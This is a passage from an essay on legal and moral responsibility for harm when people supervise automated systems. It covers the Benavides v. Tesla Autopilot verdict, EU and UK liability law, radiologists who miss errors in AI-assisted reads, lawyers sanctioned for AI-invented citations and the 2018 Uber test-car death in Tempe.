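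Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only if it showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Judge Bloom let the jury consider them because Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, as the NTSB had recommended, but did not. Four months earlier, a Florida appeals court had ruled against punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, a case about another Autopilot crash, after finding that the system was state of the art. Bloom said her case had a fuller record, including evidence that other carmakers had avoided the danger.

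Before the trial, Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce told the court that the verdict could stifle innovation, as Kang (2026) reports in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*. A manufacturers' association added that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, according to a later report by Kang (2026).

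In September, the plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argued that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products (Curley, 2026, in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026), so the court had not ruled by then.

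The argument about innovation is stronger against some defect theories than others. Restricting Autopilot to certain roads required no invention, because General Motors was already doing something similar. Braking for the side of a parked vehicle at night may well have required new technology.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also support Tesla, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026), relaying an Electrek report. If the verdict stands, they want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, which they describe as Florida's legal limit. If the limit is based on Tesla's share of the compensation, it would be about $128 million, which would bring the total down to about $170 million. If it is based on the full $129 million, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the award.

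### Bystanders and drivers at fault

Neither Benavides nor Angulo had done anything to cause the crash, so the jury had no fault of theirs to subtract. Suppose instead that McGee had been the one injured, with losses of $10 million and the same division of blame. Under comparative fault, the rule that divides responsibility for an injury by percentage, the result would depend on the state and the date:

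| Rule | What a driver who is 67% at fault recovers from the maker |
| --- | --- |
| Pure comparative fault, as in California | $3.3 million |
| Modified comparative fault, as in Florida for most injuries since March 2023 | Nothing, because the driver is more than half to blame |
| Contributory negligence, as in Alabama and a few other places | Usually nothing, because any fault can bar a negligence claim |

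Bystanders can also lose money because of the driver's fault. Florida makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla owed 33% of the compensation and the plaintiffs had to seek the rest from McGee, the driver. Some states let an innocent victim collect the whole amount from any defendant, who then has to seek the others' shares from them.

Tesla had won earlier cases by blaming the driver. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose Model S hit a kerb while she was using Autopilot on a city street. That October a Riverside County jury cleared Tesla over the death of Micah Lee, whose Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree. Lee had been drinking, and Marquette University Law School contrasts him with the blameless victims in Florida.

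An innocent plaintiff avoids a reduction in damages for fault but still has to prove a defect. Lee's two passengers were badly hurt and also sued, and they lost although they had not been driving. Their lawyers had argued that Autopilot malfunctioned and steered the car off the road, but the jury found no manufacturing defect. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* had an easier task in one respect, because they could argue that Autopilot had worked as designed and that the design encouraged inattention.

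Dividing fault can leave makers with too little reason to improve a design. In the camera example, adding the camera costs $100 and prevents $200 of expected harm. If juries regularly assign two thirds of the blame to drivers, the maker expects to pay only $66 of that $200 and saves money by omitting the camera. It expects to pay even less if most victims are drivers whose own fault bars their claims. Punitive damages can make up the difference, but not precisely. In *Benavides*, they raised what Tesla owed to $243 million, nearly twice the total compensation the jury had set for all the harm.

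### The European Union's new directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and holds makers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Courts have to take reasonably foreseeable use into account. According to the directive's introductory text, this includes some misuse, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. The text also states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. European plaintiffs will therefore be able to cite an official text for much of what Latin had to argue from psychology.

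The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A hospital patient might rely on this second presumption if a diagnostic tool did not meet the AI Act's requirement of effective human oversight, once that requirement applies.

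In very technical cases, a claimant may face excessive difficulty in proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, even after disclosure. The court must then presume the unproven point if the claimant shows that it is likely. Makers can rebut all of these presumptions.

Under the directive, a third party's carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes the victim, but the victim's own carelessness can reduce or cancel it. If the directive had governed *Benavides*, McGee would have been a third party. Tesla would have owed the plaintiffs all of their compensation instead of 33%, and could then have tried to recover part of it from him under national law. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award far less than American juries for pain and suffering.

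### Britain's line between driving and being driven

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the driver's responsibility depend on whether the government has authorised the car as self-driving. The government can authorise a car only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. A company is then responsible for how the car drives, and the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from most offences that arise from the driving. The immunity lasts until the car has asked the user to take over and given them enough time to do so. Much of the Act still needs detailed regulations, and the government has been aiming for full implementation in the second half of 2027.

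A 2018 law makes the insurer pay for injuries when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The injured person does not have to prove a defect first, and the insurer can claim against the maker afterwards.

None of this protects someone in McGee's position. Drivers using Autopilot and similar systems remain responsible, and the ordinary law of negligence and product liability applies. The Act does make it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that is likely to confuse drivers about whether it can drive itself, which addresses one source of the expectations in *Benavides*. The sharp distinction between vehicles that drive themselves and those that need supervision makes responsibility clear, but it doesn't help supervising drivers stay attentive. It also gives makers a reason to keep selling systems that need supervision, since they can still argue that the driver was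 responsible.

### When a clinician stands between the tool and the patient

Like Benavides, a patient injured by a wrong AI diagnosis was not supervising the system. The supervisor was a physician with years of training, and American law has a special rule for such cases. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug or device generally fulfils its duty to warn by warning the physician, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks.

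A software company could argue that the same rule should apply to a diagnostic tool, because it told the hospital's physicians that the tool can err and they are better placed than any patient to use that information. The argument is reasonable for a specific warning, such as "not tested on children", because a physician can act on it. It is much less convincing for a general warning, which does not identify which answers are wrong. The mammography experiments showed that a physician's training is only partial protection.

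The rule concerns warnings, so a patient can still claim that the design was defective. That is hard to prove for prescription drugs and devices under the third Restatement, which treats their design as defective only if informed clinicians would not prescribe the product to *any* class of patients. Many courts have declined to follow this standard. If it were applied to software, a badly designed interface would not count as a defect as long as the tool helped some class of patients.

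US courts have not settled whether software is a product, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot app go ahead. Approval through the FDA's most demanding route blocks many state-law claims against a device's maker. Makers of decision support that the FDA does not regulate do not have this protection.

Foreseeability would be the easiest of the five questions for the patient, since the AI Act names automation bias and trials have measured it. Showing a reasonable alternative design would be harder for the patient than for someone suing a carmaker. A driver-monitoring camera has few safety drawbacks, but some interfaces that make people reject more wrong advice also make them reject more correct advice. A maker could defend a simple interface by showing that the alternative would have harmed more patients overall.

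Proving causation may be hardest. Suppose that physicians catch 40% of a tool's errors, and that a better interface would raise this to 60%. Out of 100 errors, they now miss 60, and the better interface would have prevented 20 of those misses. The chance that it would have saved any one injured patient is therefore one in three, which falls short of "more likely than not". With *k*₁ and *k*₂ for the old and new catch rates, and assuming that nobody catches fewer errors with the new interface, the patient needs

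(*k*₂ − *k*₁) ÷ (1 − *k*₁) > ½.

Here the catch rate would have to rise above 70%. So a redesign can be well worth its cost even if no single patient can prove that its absence hurt them. Evidence about the particular user can change the odds, as McGee's strikeouts did. A hospital's logs might show that the physician accepted the diagnosis four seconds after it appeared, on an interface that could have required them to look at the scan.

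If the patient proves a defect and its effect, an American jury may divide the fault among the maker, the hospital and the physician. Under the EU directive, the physician would count as a third party, so the patient could claim full compensation from the maker even if the physician was careless. The physician could still face a malpractice claim in either case.

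## Judging the person who missed the error

In a malpractice claim, the court has to decide whether the physician took reasonable care. This is awkward when the mistake was a lapse, because reasonable people sometimes lapse.

Imagine a radiologist who reads 80 scans in a ten-hour shift with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. In the ninth hour, the tool reports a scan as normal. A small bleed is visible, but she glances at the scan and accepts the report. The patient appears to be having a stroke, so a colleague gives a drug that dissolves clots. The drug makes the bleeding worse, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage.

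Suppose she checks 99.5% of scans properly. She still has about a one in three chance of lapsing at least once in a shift, and over 200 shifts she lapses about 80 times. If the tool is wrong on 3% of scans, and she lapses no more often on those, two or three of the 80 lapses coincide with a wrong report and nobody notices the rest. Negligence law usually treats each of those two or three as a breach of duty if it injures someone.

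### Precautions that people have to repeat

Mark Grady, a law professor, examined this problem in *Why Are People Negligent?* (1988). Some precautions are durable. A hospital that buys a dialysis machine protects patients for years. Others, such as checking the machine before each session, last only a moment, so staff have to keep repeating them. Nobody can repeat a check thousands of times without missing one, and coming close would take more effort than it was worth. Courts nevertheless tend to find negligence whenever a missed check injures someone.

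Grady used this to explain why malpractice claims had multiplied while medicine improved. Before dialysis, people died of kidney failure and nobody was at fault. Dialysis keeps such patients alive, but every check that staff forget can lead to a lawsuit. AI tools could have the same effect. Missing a bleed too faint for most radiologists to see used to be bad luck, but if a tool has marked the bleed, ignoring the mark may be negligence.

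Courts have a practical reason to be strict. A single lapse doesn't show whether the defendant is usually careful, and there is seldom a record of how often they lapse.

Cooter and Porat (2014), in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, distinguish between taking a precaution and reducing the chance of failing to take it. In their example, a driver on the long road from San Francisco to Los Angeles aims for 65 miles an hour, below the limit of 70. Near the end his attention slips, the car reaches 73, and he has an accident he would have avoided at 70. They call keeping to a reasonable speed a first-order precaution. Sleeping well, stopping for coffee and aiming below the limit are second-order precautions, because they make a lapse less likely or less harmful. Under the usual rule, the driver is liable even if he did all of these.

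The radiologist's first-order precaution is examining the scan. Her second-order precautions include resting before the shift, taking breaks and forming her own opinion before she reads the tool's.

Courts sometimes forgive a lapse. In 1995 a Minnesota appeals court upheld a jury's decision to excuse a policeman who hit the car in front while hanging up his radio microphone. Many courts also expect less of people in a sudden emergency they did not cause. Cooter and Porat find that courts are more lenient with doctors who prepared properly but judged wrongly than with doctors who made mistakes in carrying out a decision.

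It isn't obvious how to classify accepting an AI's report. If the radiologist studied the bright spot and decided it was harmless, she made a judgement. If she assumed that the tool had checked it, her case is closer to *Powell v. Kleinman*, a Californian case that Cooter and Porat discuss. The doctors there had assumed, without confirming, that hospital staff had tested a patient's spinal cord. The court held that the doctors could be liable for that assumption, but not for their initial judgement that tests were unnecessary.

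Cooter and Porat want courts to accept a "lapse defense" more generally. A defendant who lapsed would escape liability by proving that their second-order precautions were reasonable. This would give people a reason to take such precautions and record them. Most radiologists would have found it hard to provide this proof in 2014, but a hospital that seeds errors into live work can now show how often each radiologist catches a wrong report.

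The defence would cover only lapses. Cooter and Porat would treat it as intentional fault if a driver swerved while reaching for a cassette on the floor. George McGee, the driver in *Benavides*, was reaching for his phone, so he could not have used the defence either.

Cooter and Porat point out that causation would be hard to prove here too. If a driver's poor preparation raises the chance of an accident from 3% to 4%, it accounts for only one such accident in four, too few to meet the usual standard of proof. A court could presume that the poor preparation caused the accident, or make the driver pay for a quarter of the harm.

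My radiologist's patient would have a more basic objection, since a successful defence could leave the patient with nothing. Cooter and Porat support the defence in medicine partly because doctors benefit society by more than they earn, and liability for every lapse discourages people from practising. That reasoning justifies sparing the doctor but not leaving the patient with the loss, so a hospital or an insurer would have to pay instead.

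### Whether a lapse deserves blame

A court can order someone to pay damages without deciding that they are a bad person. But a hospital considering discipline, or a prosecutor considering charges, also has to ask whether the person deserves blame.

Michael Zimmerman argues in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997) that people who do wrong without realising it deserve blame only if they are to blame for not realising it. That requires an earlier choice they knew was wrong. Gideon Rosen takes a similar position in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) and adds that such choices are so hard to identify that we can rarely be confident anyone deserves blame.

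On this view, the radiologist is blameless unless we can trace her lapse to something like knowingly working while too tired. Complacency makes this difficult because it builds up over thousands of skipped checks that do no harm, and she may never have thought that any of them was wrong. But if she knew that hospital rules required her to examine every scan and decided to stop, we can blame her for that decision.

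George Sher thinks this excuses too many people. In *Who Knew?* (2009), he describes a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. A crisis at the school distracts her, and she forgets the dog. She never chose to put it at risk, but most of us would still hold her responsible. Sher argues that people can be responsible for missing something when they had evidence that should have alerted them and the failure comes from the attitudes and traits that make them who they are.

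The radiologist had the evidence of the bleed on her screen, but it is harder to say whether she missed it because of her character. Impatience with routine scans would count against her, but almost anyone might have missed the bleed after nine hours of work with a growing queue.

In *Vigilance and Control* (2020), Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas define vigilance as the capacity to keep one's commitments in mind and recall them at the right moment, which is broader than watching a display for rare signals. People can be to blame for failing to use this capacity, even if they were unaware of the failure. A radiologist who checked the previous 70 scans probably had the capacity. However, the results from Mackworth's observers and from the experts who missed cancers in routine screening suggest that long watches and rare targets make it harder to use.

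Santiago Amaya's *Slips* (2013) concerns people who know what to do, are able to do it and want to do it, but still do something else. For example, someone who means to stop at the shop drives straight home. Such a slip does not show that the person cared too little or lacked the skill. In later work with John Doris, Amaya argues that mistakes of this kind can still deserve blame. If the radiologist meant to examine every scan but clicked "accept" out of habit, she made a slip. Telling her to care more would do little good, because she already cared, but moving the button might help.

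I find Murray and Vargas's approach the most useful for organisations, because they can investigate whether somebody had a fair chance to be vigilant. Zimmerman's and Rosen's approaches require evidence about what the person was thinking months earlier, and Sher's requires a theory of the person's character. But all of these philosophers would judge the radiologist more harshly if she had been watching a film.

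### When a clinician follows or rejects the tool

American malpractice law compares a physician with a reasonably competent physician in the same specialty and circumstances. Following an AI's incorrect advice does not by itself excuse the physician or prove negligence. If a radiologist relied on an AI and missed a bleed, the patient has to show that a competent radiologist would have found it.

W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this standard in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A physician who gives standard care is generally not liable, even if they rejected a correct but unusual recommendation from the AI. A physician who departs from standard care on the AI's advice and harms a patient is likely to be liable. The safest course for physicians is therefore to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. This could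 change if following a tool becomes part of standard care.

In an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, 71.3% of radiology claims involved diagnostic errors, compared with 27.6% of those in other specialties, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*.

Juries may not apply the standard as lawyers describe it. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in two invented cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). A radiologist missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient in one case, and a chest abnormality in a patient who died after delayed treatment in the other. Participants learned either that no AI was involved, that an AI had also missed the abnormality, or that an AI had found it. Some also learned how often the AI was wrong.

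| Brain-bleed case | Participants who sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its normal results were wrong | About one third |
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

Radiologists who had contradicted a correct AI were judged much more harshly than those who had worked without AI. Those who had agreed with a wrong AI were judged slightly less harshly than those without AI, but the difference (50.0% versus 56.3%) could be due to chance. Disclosing the AI's error rates made judgements of radiologists who had contradicted it less harsh, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

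Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic until they hear that it makes errors. But it is partly reasonable for a flag to affect how people judge a radiologist. A radiologist who has seen a warning has more reason to look again than one who has not, so missing the bleed is a worse failure. Likewise, if an AI is rarely wrong when it calls a scan normal, agreeing with it looks more sensible.

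Error rates matter because jurors see only the flag that turned out to be right. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the tool flags 18 of these and 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, are right, so a radiologist using this tool should dismiss most of its flags. A juror who doesn't know this will probably think that dismissing one was reckless.

### How juries could encourage deference

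In a second experiment, described in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether the radiologist's workflow mattered. All 282 participants read that an AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed but the radiologist had reported none. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

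Of the 142 participants who read about a single reading, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 (52.9%) of the 140 who read about two readings. The difference is about 22 percentage points, with a plausible range of 11 to 33 after allowing for chance.

This is odd in one way, because the radiologist who read the scan twice also missed the bleed twice. But a separate first reading is a second-order precaution in Cooter and Porat's sense, and it is evidence that the radiologist did not just wait for the tool. The participants seem to have given credit for it, although the law does not formally recognise this defence.

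The participants were online volunteers who judged a short description without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that they did receive a simple version of the legal standard. It also notes that nobody knows whether a double reading helps when the AI misses the abnormality too.

If real juries behave like this, a radiologist who doubts a flag has a reason to follow it anyway. Suppose she thinks it has a 2% chance of being right, and that a patient harmed by a missed bleed sues one time in five. Suppose also that patients win as often as the mock jurors sided with them, and receive $344,197, the average payment in recent radiology cases that AuntMinnie reports. Her expected cost of dismissing the flag is then about $1,000, compared with $775 for the same decision without AI and almost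 nothing for ordering another scan.

The patient and the insurer pay for that scan. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says that radiologists have incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of the follow-up. An extra scan may well be worthwhile when a bleed is possible. But if a radiologist expects to follow every flag, she has little reason to examine the flagged scan carefully, and the hospital loses the independent check it is paying for. In a suspected stroke, following a false flag could also deny the patient a drug they need.

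*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2021) supports the concern with a related experiment that surveyed 2,000 American adults. When an AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. They did not similarly favour physicians who rejected advice to give unusual care.

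Participants in Bernstein's experiments judged only radiologists who missed abnormalities, never one who accepted a false flag, so the results don't show that deferring to the tool is always safer in court. Hospitals can weaken the incentive to defer by recording first readings and keeping the tool's error rates ready for a jury. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, judging first added about a minute per case, which would come to 80 minutes over the radiologist's shift.

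### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Judges show little sympathy for lawyers who miss a language model's errors. Under American federal rules, a lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law it relies on. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the case that made the problem famous, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

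The fines did not stop the practice. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI, and it had passed 1,000 entries by the spring of 2026. The true number of cases is higher, because the database includes only those in which a judge noticed the invented material and wrote about it. Many entries concern people who represented themselves, so the total overstates the problem among lawyers.

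Some courts have moved to harsher penalties. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer defending Alabama's prison system had used ChatGPT to add citations to two filings, and colleagues who signed them did not check. Judge Anna Manasco thought fines had failed to deter lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not sanction their firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent such misuse, which the lawyers had ignored.

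In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the English High Court referred lawyers in two cases to their regulators. One of the lawyers had relied on his own client's research. The court also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such mistakes, so the duty does not fall only on the person who signs. In February 2026, a federal appeals court in New Orleans fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* for a brief with invented quotations, and indicated that it might have imposed a lesser penalty if she had been candid.

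The lawyers deserve stricter treatment than the radiologist because their check is much easier. Looking up a case takes a minute or two and settles whether it exists. A lawyer who cites ten invented cases has decided not to look, rather than had ten separate lapses of attention. Someone who checked 39 of 40 citations and overlooked the last would be more like the radiologist, and a judge could take that into account when choosing a penalty.

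### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was supervising a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, Vasquez had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up with one second left. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash.

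Several of Uber's decisions had made the car more dependent on the safety driver. Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber had designed it to delay emergency braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. After that, it would not brake hard unless braking could still prevent the crash. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own automatic braking to avoid interference between radar systems.

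About five months earlier, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car. The remaining operator had to supervise the driving and record unusual events on a tablet. A second crew member did not help Skitka's students catch errors, but a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed a video playing on a phone.

Uber knew that some of its operators broke its rule against using phones. Over about ten months it identified 18 of them, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash.

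The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. According to ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack*, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

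Uber reportedly settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to FreightWaves' *Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to fatal crash*. In March 2019 Arizona prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to the programme and had looked down at work messages on another phone. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

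In *Death By Uber 4*, human-factors consultant Marc Green finds it inexplicable that the NTSB called the operator the probable cause and Uber only a contributor. He notes that the car had completed its test route 72 times without trouble, and he considers the operator's loss of vigilance inevitable.

He is right that nobody should expect a supervisor to react like someone who is driving. But Vasquez had been behind the wheel for only about 19 minutes, and she started the video herself. If the NTSB's account is correct, even Zimmerman could blame her, provided she knew it was wrong. Complacency helps explain why starting the video felt safe, but she chose to do it, so it was not a lapse.

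The operator's guilt does not settle whether Uber was also at fault. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds, and required a break after two hours. It could have done all of this earlier. When prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, it meant only that they saw no basis for a criminal charge, which requires much more than a preventable risk.

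### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology, whereas a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The public and sometimes investigators then hold the nearest person responsible for events they had little control over.

Her main examples predate current AI. In 1979 operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and managers had ignored problems with the filters for weeks. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. American coverage concentrated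 on the pilots' confusion, but two of the three had flown mainly in highly automated Airbuses, and Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of this type because of icing.

Elish does not claim that operators always take the blame. When the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press reported a computer error. The accidents had come to light slowly, so investigators had already found the software fault by then. The technicians also could not have seen that the machine was malfunctioning.

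In Tempe, the police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against Vasquez, the operator. The later division of punishment fits Elish's description. But the operators at Three Mile Island misunderstood their instruments, while Vasquez apparently was not looking at the road. The case is good evidence that a company can escape punishment for a dangerous system, but weaker evidence that the operator was innocent.

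Critics can reply that users have less reason to check if they know they will be excused. Users who bear only a small part of the loss from an error already have too little incentive to check, and those who bear none of it have no financial incentive. Professional pride and concern for patients still give them some reason to check, but many participants in the experiments on complacency presumably had both.

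This reply is right about choices but much weaker about slips. The threat of a lawsuit can persuade a radiologist to take her breaks or put her phone away, but she can't will herself to notice the one faint bleed among 80 scans. Cooter and Porat's distinction offers a way to keep the incentive without demanding the impossible, by judging users on how well they prepared and how they normally check, and excusing the occasional lapse that remains. A hospital also needs staff to report the errors they missed, which they are less likely to do if each report could end their career.

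People can blame the employer or the maker without excusing the user. Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, but she objects that "human error" usually refers to the operator and not to the people who designed the system.

### Dividing responsibility for the missed bleed

The radiologist who accepted the wrong report in her ninth hour works at a hospital that assigns 80 scans per shift, although its own timings show that a radiologist can read only 60 properly. The tool missed 30% of small bleeds in its maker's tests, but the manual gives only an overall accuracy of 97%.

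| Factor | The facts | Effect on responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the user could have found the error | Most radiologists see this bleed when they read the scan properly | More for the radiologist |
| Whether it was a choice or a lapse | She was tired and behind, and meant to examine every scan | Less for the radiologist |
| Her usual standard of checking | She catches 78% of seeded errors, and her colleagues average 70% | Less for the radiologist |
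| Who controlled the time available | The hospital set the caseload and knew it was too high | More for the hospital |
| Who knew about this weakness of the tool | The maker knew, and did not tell the hospital | More for the maker |
| How the design affected checking | A green "normal" label appears before the scan opens | More for the maker |

An organisation with good records can also estimate how likely it is that each failure contributed. Suppose that radiologists lapse on 0.2% of scans at 60 per shift and on 0.5% at 80. Then 60% of the lapses at the higher caseload would not have happened at the lower one, so the hospital's caseload probably caused this lapse. Suppose also that the rate would have fallen from 0.5% to 0.4% if the maker had told radiologists about small bleeds. Then there is a one in five chance that telling them would have prevented this lapse. These figures are not shares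 of fault, because either precaution might have prevented the same lapse.

On these facts, I would assign most of the responsibility to the hospital, a substantial part to the maker and a small part to the radiologist. The hospital could have reduced every radiologist's caseload, which would have helped every patient, but it saved money by not doing so. The maker's omission is serious because users who know where a tool is weak can look harder there. The radiologist still had the scan in front of her, but her record suggests that replacing her would make the department worse.

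A court might divide the fault differently, but that may not change the patient's compensation. An employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, so if the hospital employs the radiologist, the hospital or its insurer pays her share as well as the hospital's own. The division then matters mainly for how much the maker pays and whether the hospital should discipline her.

Other facts would change the answer. If the hospital had assigned 60 scans and the radiologist had been watching a film, most of the responsibility would be hers. If she had also missed most seeded errors for six months, the hospital would share that responsibility, because it would have kept her on the rota despite having the results.
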